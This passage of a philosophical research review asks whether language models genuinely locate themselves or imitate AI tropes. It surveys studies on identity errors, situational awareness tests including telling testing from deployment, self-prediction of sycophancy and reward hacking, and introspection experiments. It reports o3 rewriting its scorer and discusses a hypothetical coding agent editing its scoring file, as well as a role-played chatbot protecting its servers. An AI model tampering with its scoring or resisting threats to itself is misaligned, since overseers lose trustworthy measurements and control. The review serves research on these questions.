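Many real models are wrong about who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. Baidu's ERNIE named a company called "OpenCore AI".

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to provoke such mistakes. They hid questions about a model's name, developer and country of origin inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. If a model avoided the question, another model pressed it with up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a false identity in the first person in 82 per cent of its conversations, and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 per cent. GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. Their low scores don't prove that they answered correctly, because a model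 that kept refusing to answer also counted as making no mistake. Some prompts also set up an imaginary situation, so some of the false answers may have been role-play.

One likely cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that language models guessing who wrote a text attributed most of MiniMax-M2.5's writing to Claude. In February 2026, the month M2.5 came out, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had distilled Claude. If a model with this history named Anthropic as its maker, it would be wrong, but its answer would reflect something real about its training that it could not have learned from stories about AIs.

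A model may give its correct name only because it was trained to repeat it. Kimi's rate of false identities fell from 61 per cent in version K2.5 to 11 per cent in K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74 to 14 per cent between versions. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have trained the newer versions more heavily on their identity, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the models' improved accuracy doesn't show that they became any better at working out their own situation.

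An experiment on older models gives the clearest evidence that right and wrong names can come from the same process. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, first asked models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions like "Which version of Claude are you?", and both answered that they were Claude 2.0. The question strongly suggests the answer, so this is weak evidence of what the models would have called themselves unprompted. But Lehr and colleagues used the API, which lacks the standing instructions that tell ChatGPT its name, so they could choose an identity for each model.

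Researchers gave the models lists of words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. When a single line in the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it matched GPT with words like "I" and "mine", and Gemini with words like "they", 98 per cent of the time. When the line identified it as Gemini, it did so only 6 per cent of the time. It also matched GPT with good words and Gemini with bad ones 94 per cent of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and almost never when told it was Gemini. Without any such line, it showed no clear preference. The same kind of sentence in the same place produced a true self-description in one case and a false one in the other, so it would be strange to call only the true one self-location.

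Lehr and colleagues deny that this is role-playing, partly because Gemini's bias remained when they also told it to be neutral. That isn't decisive, since a model could play a biased Gemini despite the instruction. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a difference inside the model. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to test whether the models represented certain false statements as true. The characters would have accepted these statements, for example that light travels through an invisible ether.

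A prompt alone made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer every question about its identity in character. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice worked nearly as well. But this fine-tuning raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, and the model kept asserting them just 14 per cent of the time when questioned. More thorough training, on a written account of the character's outlook and on its reflections about itself, raised them by 0.12, and the model kept asserting them 62 per cent of the time.

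Sturgeon and colleagues tested models' beliefs about the world rather than about themselves, so their results apply only indirectly to a model that calls itself Claude. But they expose a gap in the accuracy proposal, which doesn't specify whether a model's words or its beliefs have to be accurate. A model could call itself Claude while its internal activity marks the statement as false, and the studies of mistaken identity measured only words. A wrong name also may not be superficial, because developers shape an assistant's character with methods closer to the more thorough training than to a prompt.

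### Models that lose track of the century

People who are lost still have beliefs about where they are. If one of Perry's campers thinks they are in one valley when they are in another, he has still located himself, but incorrectly. A definition of self-location that requires accuracy would count his mistake, and every other failed attempt at self-location, as imitation.

A model that is wrong about the date is a good test, since it may not be repeating anything. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. It followed earlier discoveries, including a 2025 finding that training on outdated bird names led models to behave as if they lived in the nineteenth century. A program wrote descriptions of possible datasets, fine-tuned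 a small Qwen model on each resulting dataset, kept the descriptions that worked best and revised them.

One of the datasets contains 150 short exchanges of household advice, on topics such as yellowing monstera leaves and removing a stripped screw. Before training on it, the model had never answered as if it lived in the past. Afterwards, when someone asked for the approximate year, it replied "I'd say around 1892." Three language models read the whole dataset and tried to pick its side effect from eight options, but all three picked wrong answers.

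The model can't have copied the false answer from the dataset, which contains advice about houseplants and nothing about old-fashioned people or AIs. The training may instead have changed which of its existing characters the model speaks as, in the way Marks and colleagues suggest. The answer would then be a kind of imitation, but Ye and colleagues leave the explanation open. The error alone doesn't show that the model was imitating, because a model that sincerely tried to work out the date from poor evidence could also be wrong by a century.

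The effect is weak in this example. Only 6 of the model's 81 answers showed any sign of a historical setting, and besides the answer about 1892, the ones Ye and colleagues quote are set in the 1950s and the early 1900s. The answer about 1892 also placed the Great Fire of London in that year, when it happened in 1666, so this small model may just be producing muddled answers that don't reflect any consistent date. Some datasets in the collection didn't produce the same effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. But 85 per cent of the datasets that produced historical answers had the same effect on all five other models Ye and colleagues tried, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

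### A test on which human answers are wrong

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure how much models know about themselves and their circumstances. It has more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, which documents a later version of the test. In the "human defaults" task, the answer a person would normally give is false for a language model. A model gets these questions wrong if it continues text as a human author would, as Šekrst's small Pythia model did.

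Claude 3 Haiku answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly when Inspect Evals ran the test, and the larger Claude 3 Opus answered 95 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only Opus had a prompt reminding it that it was a language model. With that reminder, a model only needs to work out what is true of language models in general.

A high score on this task is good evidence that a model isn't imitating people. But the model could still be imitating AIs, since copying the assistants in its example dialogues would also produce the right answers. The dispute about self-location is mostly about AI tropes, so the task leaves most of it unresolved.

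Other tasks are harder to pass by copying. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* includes tasks in which a model has to count the tokens in a string of rare words, or predict how it would itself continue a passage. A model can't learn from an ordinary book that "Bramantesque procrastination lit" has seven tokens, because nobody writes that number down. One category in *SAD* is called "anti-imitation". *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour raised its score on predicting its next token from 26 to 41 per cent but left its overall *SAD* score about the same. This suggests that *SAD* measures several different abilities.

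Models did worst at identifying their circumstances. One task shows a model a piece of text and asks whether it most likely saw that text in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Haiku got 30 per cent right and Opus 47, where guessing would give 25. When they had to tell testing from deployment, they got 50 and 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Opus could therefore be right about nearly everything that distinguishes a language model from a person and still be unable to tell whether it was being tested, which is much closer to what a tampering agent might want to know.

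Both models date from 2024, and newer ones do better. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* tracks scores on a shorter version of the dataset, with five multiple-choice tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored highest, at 85 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79. GPT-4o scored 59 and Claude 3 Haiku 54. The list includes no model released in 2026, and it doesn't break the totals down by task, so newer models may have improved on general facts about language models, on identifying their own circumstances, or on both.

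It is also unclear what the total measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, so a high score may partly reflect general ability. In addition, TakeOverBench lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 50 per cent as a base model and 51 per cent after post-training. Post-training taught Šekrst's OLMo 2 model to call itself an AI, and if it did the same for Llama 2, the total barely reflected the change.

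### What models can predict about themselves

A better test of self-knowledge would use facts that differ from one model to another. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, then compared the predictions with what the models did. Its nine evaluations covered behaviour such as reward hacking, sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. The twelve models came from six companies and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning, with the two versions counted separately.

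Each evaluation has many conditions. In the one on sycophancy, for instance, a condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject after a user objects. The model predicts a rate for every condition, and Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions by their Pearson correlation with the measured rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

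Here *ŷᵢ* is the predicted rate for condition *i*, *yᵢ* is the measured rate, and the bars mark averages over all conditions. The correlation is positive if the model tends to predict above-average rates where its measured rates are above average. It is 1 if the predicted and measured rates lie on a rising straight line, near 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if the model tends to get the order backwards. It does not depend on the overall level of the rates, so a model that gives in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time in three subjects but predicts 1, 2 and 3 per cent still scores 1, although its predictions are far too low. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere, such as never giving in, is scored 0.

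To check whether a good prediction was specific to the model, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also tried to predict each model's behaviour from other models' answers about themselves and from other models' measured behaviour. The table gives the average correlations.

| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
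| Description of the situation, question about itself | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Exact test questions, question about itself | +0.24 | +0.29 |
| Exact test questions, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.38 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.53 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.89 |

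From a description alone, models could hardly predict their own behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. A model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27. So the models mostly had a general picture of how AI assistants behave, which they applied to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar think this picture probably comes from text about AI assistants. Self-classification combined with general knowledge would produce this result.

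The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The larger models were not detectably better at self-prediction than the smaller ones, although the uncertainty is too great to rule out a slight advantage.

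For reward hacking, the models had little to find out about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model with the expression

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If *r*<sub>pool</sub> is 0.89 and *c* is 0.94, for example, the result is about 0.10. That is also roughly their estimate for reward hacking, and they treat it as an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because a model might have no way of reporting some of the remaining variation. The models mostly cheated in the same situations as one another. Their failure to beat the generic question here is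 therefore weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge.

The test is more informative where models differ more. The model-specific share reached 0.97 in the evaluations of whether agents break a policy while carrying out a task. When models were given the exact questions in these evaluations, their answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than their answers about agents in general did, by about 0.2 on each of two measures. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model about as well on one measure and better on the other, so the improvement does not show self-knowledge. The models also saw only the opening of each task, and even a model with excellent self-knowledge might struggle to predict a long series of actions from so little information.

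This contrast matters for the coding agent that edits its scoring file, because the reward-hacking evaluation uses single questions and answers, while the agent works through many steps with tools. If tampering is more like the agents' policy violations than like the single questions, models may differ a good deal in when they tamper, and the figure of 0.10 would be too low.

### Why a general belief may be enough

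Accuracy is still useful as evidence. A model that can't tell testing from deployment hasn't identified that part of its situation, however fluently it describes itself. A correct answer is stronger evidence when the model is unlikely to have found it in a text or inferred it from what AIs are generally like. Asking a model who made it is therefore a poor test, because a developer can put the answer in the prompt. A better test is to ask whether it cheats more than its competitors on a particular kind of task.

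However, an agent may not need accurate knowledge of its own peculiarities to tamper with its reward. Where there is only one scoring file, it needs only to believe that it is a coding agent and that editing such files raises coding agents' scores. A developer who found that a model had almost no accurate self-knowledge of this kind would therefore have no reason to conclude that it won't tamper.

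General beliefs raise a further problem for the proposal, because their accuracy can change while the model stays the same. When novelists and essayists first wrote that AIs would seize control of their own reward, this was false of every existing AI. METR has since recorded o3 rewriting the program that scored it. Suppose two identical models have learned from the same old stories that AIs tamper with their scores, and each applies this to itself. One never gets the chance, while the other has access to its scoring file and edits it. The belief is false of the first model and true of the second, so the accuracy proposal would call the first an imitator and say the second had located itself, although both hold the belief for the same reason.

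## Whether dependence on the model's actual situation draws the line

Another proposal for separating self-location from imitation is that a model locates itself when its self-description depends on the facts, as a working fuel gauge depends on the fuel. A working gauge may be slightly off, but its needle falls as the tank empties. A gauge jammed at half full is right whenever the tank happens to be half full, but the driver learns nothing from it, because the needle would be in the same place if the tank were empty. Two identical models that learned from old stories to expect that they will tamper with their scores are like the jammed gauge. They would expect it whether or not they ever got the chance, so on this proposal neither has located itself.

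### The test

Grounding is the dependence of a self-description on the fact it describes. To test for it, a researcher keeps the model's training text and prompt the same, changes the fact, and checks whether the self-description changes to match. Let *F* be a feature of the model's situation, such as the name of the script that scores its code, and let *F*(*s*) be the value of that feature in situation *s*. Let *D*(*t*, *p*, *s*) be the value the model ascribes to itself in that situation, after training on text *t* and receiving prompt *p*. The self-description is grounded if

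$$D(t,p,s)=F(s)\quad\text{and}\quad D(t,p,s')=F(s')$$

for situations *s* and *s′* in which the feature has different values. Models are erratic, so in practice researchers compare how often a model gives a description when it is true and when it is false.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this kind of dependence on a model's internal states "grounding." In Lindsey's example, a model gives an accurate but ungrounded self-description when it calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. The definition above extends the idea to facts outside the network, such as which file scores the current attempt.

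Šekrst's causation condition leads to the same question of whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. The condition doesn't require the speaker to be reliable in general. She connects it with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a signal carries information about a source only if it depends on that source in some lawful way. The jammed gauge therefore carries no information about the fuel, even when its reading is correct.

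The dependence test handles the cases that cause trouble for an accuracy test. Suppose a model repeats a novelist's lucky guess that a script called judge.py scores its code. If the developer renamed the script, the model would still say judge.py, so its description is ungrounded. Now suppose an agent is wrong about its own name but identifies its scoring file by a folder name that the file contains. If a different file had contained that folder name, the agent would have chosen that file instead, so its belief about the file is grounded even though its belief about its name is not.

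### A fact that nobody can vary

The test needs two situations that differ in the relevant feature. "I am a trained AI" is true of every language model, so there is no second situation to compare. To vary this fact, a researcher would need an untrained system that had been trained on the same text, which is a contradiction.

People have beliefs of this kind too, since nobody can remove a person's brain and then ask whether they still believe they have one. Šekrst considers a similar objection, that people's answer when asked whether they are conscious doesn't vary with anything. She replies that a particular report need not vary with the fact, as long as the faculty that produces it responds to the speaker's states.

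That reply is less helpful for models, because a model may not have a single faculty for describing itself. Lindsey tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could notice interference with its internal activity and whether it could disown words that someone else had put in its response. The two abilities were most sensitive to intervention at different depths in the network, and Lindsey concludes that models use several mechanisms in different contexts. A model could therefore respond to one fact about itself and merely recite another.

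So the test can't directly settle whether "I am an AI" is grounded, but researchers can apply it to features that differ between models or runs, such as the reward in use, a habit that only one copy has, or the file that scores the current attempt.

### What training can pass on

Example dialogues are the most direct way to tell a model about itself. A developer training a model called OLMo can write dialogues in which the assistant gives its name as OLMo. If the model had a different name, the developer would have written that name instead, so the model's belief depends indirectly on its actual name. But the belief fails the test as stated, because if the developer renamed the model and kept the same dialogues, the model would still call itself OLMo.

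Holding the text fixed is meant to expose beliefs that come from texts like the lucky novel, which would have read the same whatever the developer did. But when people write a text because of a fact, the text is part of the path from the fact to the belief, so it is fairer to ask whether they would have written something different if the fact had been different. If so, the belief is grounded by testimony, even though the model has no other access to the fact.

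This kind of grounding depends on how well informed and careful the writers are. Dialogues are often adapted from earlier collections, as OLMo 2's were from Tülu 3. "I am an AI" is still true of any model that learns from reused dialogues, but a name copied along with them stays the same whichever model is trained, so it may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on outcomes, so if a developer kept the tasks and changed the reward, the model would acquire different habits. Its habits therefore depend on the reward in use, but its statements about itself may not depend on its situation in this way. Training makes them do so only if the grader can check them. For example, if a grader rewards the statement "all the tests passed" only when the tests did pass, training favours whatever makes the model's statement depend on the test results. As Šekrst argues, preference training can't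 do this for statements about inner states, because nobody choosing between answers can check those states.

Outcomes could also teach an agent to recognise its scoring file. Suppose an agent edits files during training, and its reward goes up when it edits the file that computes the score but not when it edits a similar file that doesn't. The agent could learn to pick out the scoring file without any text telling it how. That would ground its choice in its actual situation, even if it couldn't put any belief about the file into words.

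### Habits that the training text never describes

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a habit that it learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated risky choices without naming the habit. When they asked one model how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it answered "risk-seeking".

Plunkett and colleagues varied the fact more freely, as Lindsey recounts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A model can't learn a randomly generated weight from a story about AIs, so this is good evidence of grounding. But the ability isn't dependable. Betley and colleagues found this kind of self-awareness in models that hadn't been trained to report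 their learned behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which describes a method for training models to do so, calls the untrained ability unreliable.

Instilling a habit by fine-tuning requires adding examples of it, so the training text in these experiments isn't strictly fixed. But the researchers keep any description of the habit out of the new text.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. This made the models harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the change. At each stage, they asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil, on a scale where 1 is fully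 misaligned. The average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Trope imitation could also produce this result. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthens a model's features for villainous characters, and villains in fiction often admit that they are evil. If the wrong answers made GPT-4.1 play a villain and the right answers made it stop, its behaviour and self-ratings would change together because both came from the character. The ratings would still help a developer predict the model's behaviour, but the model would be describing that character rather than its own record.

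Some of the figures fit this explanation. After the trivia models were corrected, their average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two smaller models still gave harmful replies but no longer rated themselves as especially harmful. The comparison is rough, because Vaugrante and colleagues measured harmfulness by the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, a stock character explains "I am evil" much better than it explains a correctly reported random weight.

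In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues asked models about facts too trivial to belong to any persona, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time on new sets of tasks. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

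Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This also changed how it answered other prompts. The new training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so its self-description had partly followed the change, although the model had not been told about it.

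The suggested explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally works out what it would answer, then identifies the second character of that answer. A prediction made this way changes when the behaviour changes, because the same computation produces both. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, no better than if they had always given the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user who questioned their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

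The evidence from models without this special training is mixed. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour (access an outsider lacks), but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

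*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) uses a stricter test. It examines 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, checking whether a model's answers match its own internal probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. According to Lindsey's summary, the paper found no advantage beyond what the similarity between models would explain. But grounding doesn't require privileged access. A woman can know from a mirror that she has a cut on her forehead, even though anyone else in the room could see it just as well.

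### Concepts inserted into the network

Lindsey's own experiment fits the definition of grounding most closely, because it changes a fact inside the network without changing the text. To get a pattern that represents a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it talked about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activity at one layer while the model answered a fixed prompt, which explained that researchers can inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one.

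At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly, in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions where the right answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

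A model that has read many descriptions of people noticing their own thoughts could write another whatever its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which repeats the experiment on open models, gives an example. The base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without one, so it was imitating introspection. The post-trained version detected about 11 per cent of injections at one strength but made no false claims. Its reports were rarer than the base model's but much better evidence that a thought had been injected.

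The same study examined an OLMo model after each stage of training. After training on example dialogues, the model still couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, but after preference training it could. Preference data on any single subject produced the ability to some extent. Since imitating good dialogues wasn't enough, at least this form of self-report seems to depend on something other than copying what assistants say about themselves.

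Even a report that depends on the model's actual state may not depend on everything it describes. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the most sensitive layer, Alibaba's Qwen3 reported detecting an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75 per cent were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Its reports seem to have depended on something being unusual, and hardly at all on which concept was injected.

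Some of Qwen's claims were also confused. At one setting where its detection looked genuine, the injections led it to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real at such settings. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

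An agent has little reason to care whether somebody has inserted the concept of dust into its network, and Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and the setting unnatural. The experiment matters because it shows that an internal state can affect what a model says about itself without going through any text.

### Which messages are the model's own

In a related experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before that reply, Claude often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer depended on an internal record of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey could falsify by inserting the concept.

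A coding agent has a similar problem throughout a long task. Its context mixes its own earlier actions with the user's instructions, the contents of files and the output of commands. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mark their own messages internally. The researchers placed each of 150 neutral passages in the assistant's turn, the user's turn and a system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). In 13 of 25 open models, internal activity distinguished the passage in the assistant's turn from the same passage in the other two places.

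Li and colleagues also asked each model who had written the passage. Seven models recognised their own messages, meaning that they answered "you" clearly more often when the passage was in the assistant's turn. All seven were among the 13 with the internal mark. If marking and recognition were unrelated, the probability of this would be

$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7}=\frac{1{,}716}{480{,}700}\approx 0.004$$

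Six models had the mark but did not recognise their messages, so the mark seems to be necessary for recognition but not sufficient.

They then edited the mark in six of the models that recognised their messages. Removing it from a message in the assistant's turn reduced the rate of "you" answers to 7 per cent or less. Adding it to a user's message made the models more likely to claim that message, though the effect varied widely in size. The models could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the passage, so the edits had not simply damaged them. In a guessing game where one message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number, editing the mark also changed whether some models acted as the chooser or the guesser.

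However, Li and colleagues had supplied all the passages themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for passages in its own turn, although it had written none of them. The mark follows the role that the chat template assigns, whoever wrote the text, so the model's belief that it wrote a message is based on the message's role label. That label is usually right, because the software that runs a model normally records its output under the assistant's name, but anyone who controls the software can change the label.

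Even small details of the label matter. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out and the model answered without reasoning first, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

Models do respond to true authorship in another way. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token as they read different texts. They used the entropy

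$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to token *v*. Entropy is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers as though they were its own. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Since all the answers had the same label, the label can't explain the difference. The base version of the Llama model they tested showed almost no such effect.

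The effect also depended on the stage of training. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, training on example dialogues produced the effect only in the assistant's turn, and preference training extended it to text outside that turn. A model may therefore have two kinds of evidence about whether it wrote something, the label and the text's familiarity, and these can conflict. But lower entropy doesn't amount to a belief about authorship. G. and Lindsey found that when a Llama model stated whether somebody else had started its answer, it used a different mechanism, which compared the answer with a stored record of what it had intended to say.

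Li and colleagues suspect that the internal mark develops when models are trained by reinforcement to work as agents, because an agent that confuses its own records with other text will act badly. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lack the mark, so architecture alone doesn't produce it. Nobody has yet confirmed the suggestion by comparing one model before and after such training. If it is right, these models learned to track something about themselves through reinforcement from outcomes, without needing any dialogue that described it.

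### Whether a file is only more text

A coding agent can also learn about its situation from the files it opens and the output of its commands. In the earlier example, the machine has two scoring files, and the one for this attempt names the agent's working folder. A researcher could swap the files' roles, along with the folder names in them, and run the same model again with the same instructions. If the agent then edited the other file, its belief about which file scores its work would be grounded even in the strict sense. It couldn't have learned this from its training text, because the folder didn't exist until the run began.

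A defender of the common-source argument could object that a file is only more text. The model receives it as tokens, just as it receives a novel in pretraining, and predicts what comes next. If reading about AIs can't amount to self-knowledge, reading one more document seems unlikely to.

The objection is right about the medium, but the distinction depends on whether the text in front of the reader would change with his location. Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, might find out where he is from a sign marked "sixth floor". The sign is text, and so is the guidebook in his pocket that describes every floor. On another floor he would see a different sign but have the same guidebook. A training corpus is like the guidebook, and a file that the agent opens during its task can be like the sign.

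*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that could support a stronger objection. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If they then say they have a fever, their report is correct and partly caused by their body temperature, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues propose that an AI introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, an agent that reads its scoring file isn't introspecting, since anyone with access to the machine could read the same file.

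This is a reasonable definition of introspection, but self-location doesn't require introspection. The person with the thermometer knows that they have a fever, and can take medicine for it. Perry looked in his cart, where any other shopper could have looked, and found out that he was the one making a mess.

Song and colleagues' experiment identifies a real failure of grounding. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence about an animal or a fictional creature, then judged whether their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second study, their judgements were no more accurate than guessing and no better than another model's. The models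 had general knowledge about what high temperatures do to text, but their reports followed the prompt instead of the setting.

An agent could fail in the same way with a file. If it edited whatever was called "score.py" because scoring files often have such names, it would still edit that file if someone swapped the files' roles without renaming them. Opening a file therefore doesn't guarantee grounding, because the agent also has to use the part of the file that would have been different in another situation. Even then, an evaluator could plant a decoy that names the agent's folder and compute the real score elsewhere. The agent's belief would then be false, although the method behind it normally works.

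Grounding applies to one belief at a time, and tampering with a reward may involve several. The agent has to identify the file that scores its attempt, and it also has to be inclined to edit that file. The folder name can ground its belief about the file, while the inclination comes from reinforcement learning or from novels about machines that seize their own controls. An agent could therefore find its own scoring file by a method that would work on any machine and still be acting out the wireheading trope when it edits the file.

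## Whether any observation can tell them apart

Swapping two scoring files tests whether an agent's belief about its scorer is grounded, but a model that is only acting might also pass if it acts well enough. Suppose a model is playing an AI that knows it is a trained system and wants a high score. Such an AI would look for the file that scores its attempt, so the model looks for it. If someone swapped the files, the AI would notice and edit the other one, and so would a model playing it faithfully. On this view, no experiment can separate acting out a story from self-location, because playing the part always means doing whatever a self-locating AI would do.

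### A part played perfectly

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. When it plays twenty questions, it doesn't choose an object at the start. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that fits its earlier replies. They think a chatbot likewise keeps open a range of characters it could be playing, all consistent with the conversation so far. They call this "role-play all the way down", because they think there is no true voice behind the characters.

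A model can use technical knowledge about language models to play a character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose prompt tells it to act as a language model and whose training data include papers explaining what that means. It would not play a human, so if a user convinced it that it was under threat, it might try to protect its servers, or only the instance running that conversation, depending on its character's idea of what it is. Facts about language models would therefore make the performance more convincing, but it would still be a performance.

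Their account covers base models. They say that it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects the account, and that the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down. Coding agents have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the account may fit them badly.

Shanahan and colleagues also warn that role-played harm is still harm. If a chatbot with access to email or a bank account cheats someone, the victim is harmed even if the chatbot was playing a villain. A developer whose agent has rewritten the scoring file has also lost the same measurement under either explanation. But the same damage can have different causes, and a developer who wants to prevent it from happening again has to decide whether to change the training text or put the scorer out of the agent's reach.

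A second source of support for the sceptic is an argument about consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, start from butterflies. The viceroy evolved to look like the toxic monarch, and predators avoid it. Its colours are there because of how predators react to the resemblance, so they are poor evidence that the viceroy is toxic itself. The argument then runs:

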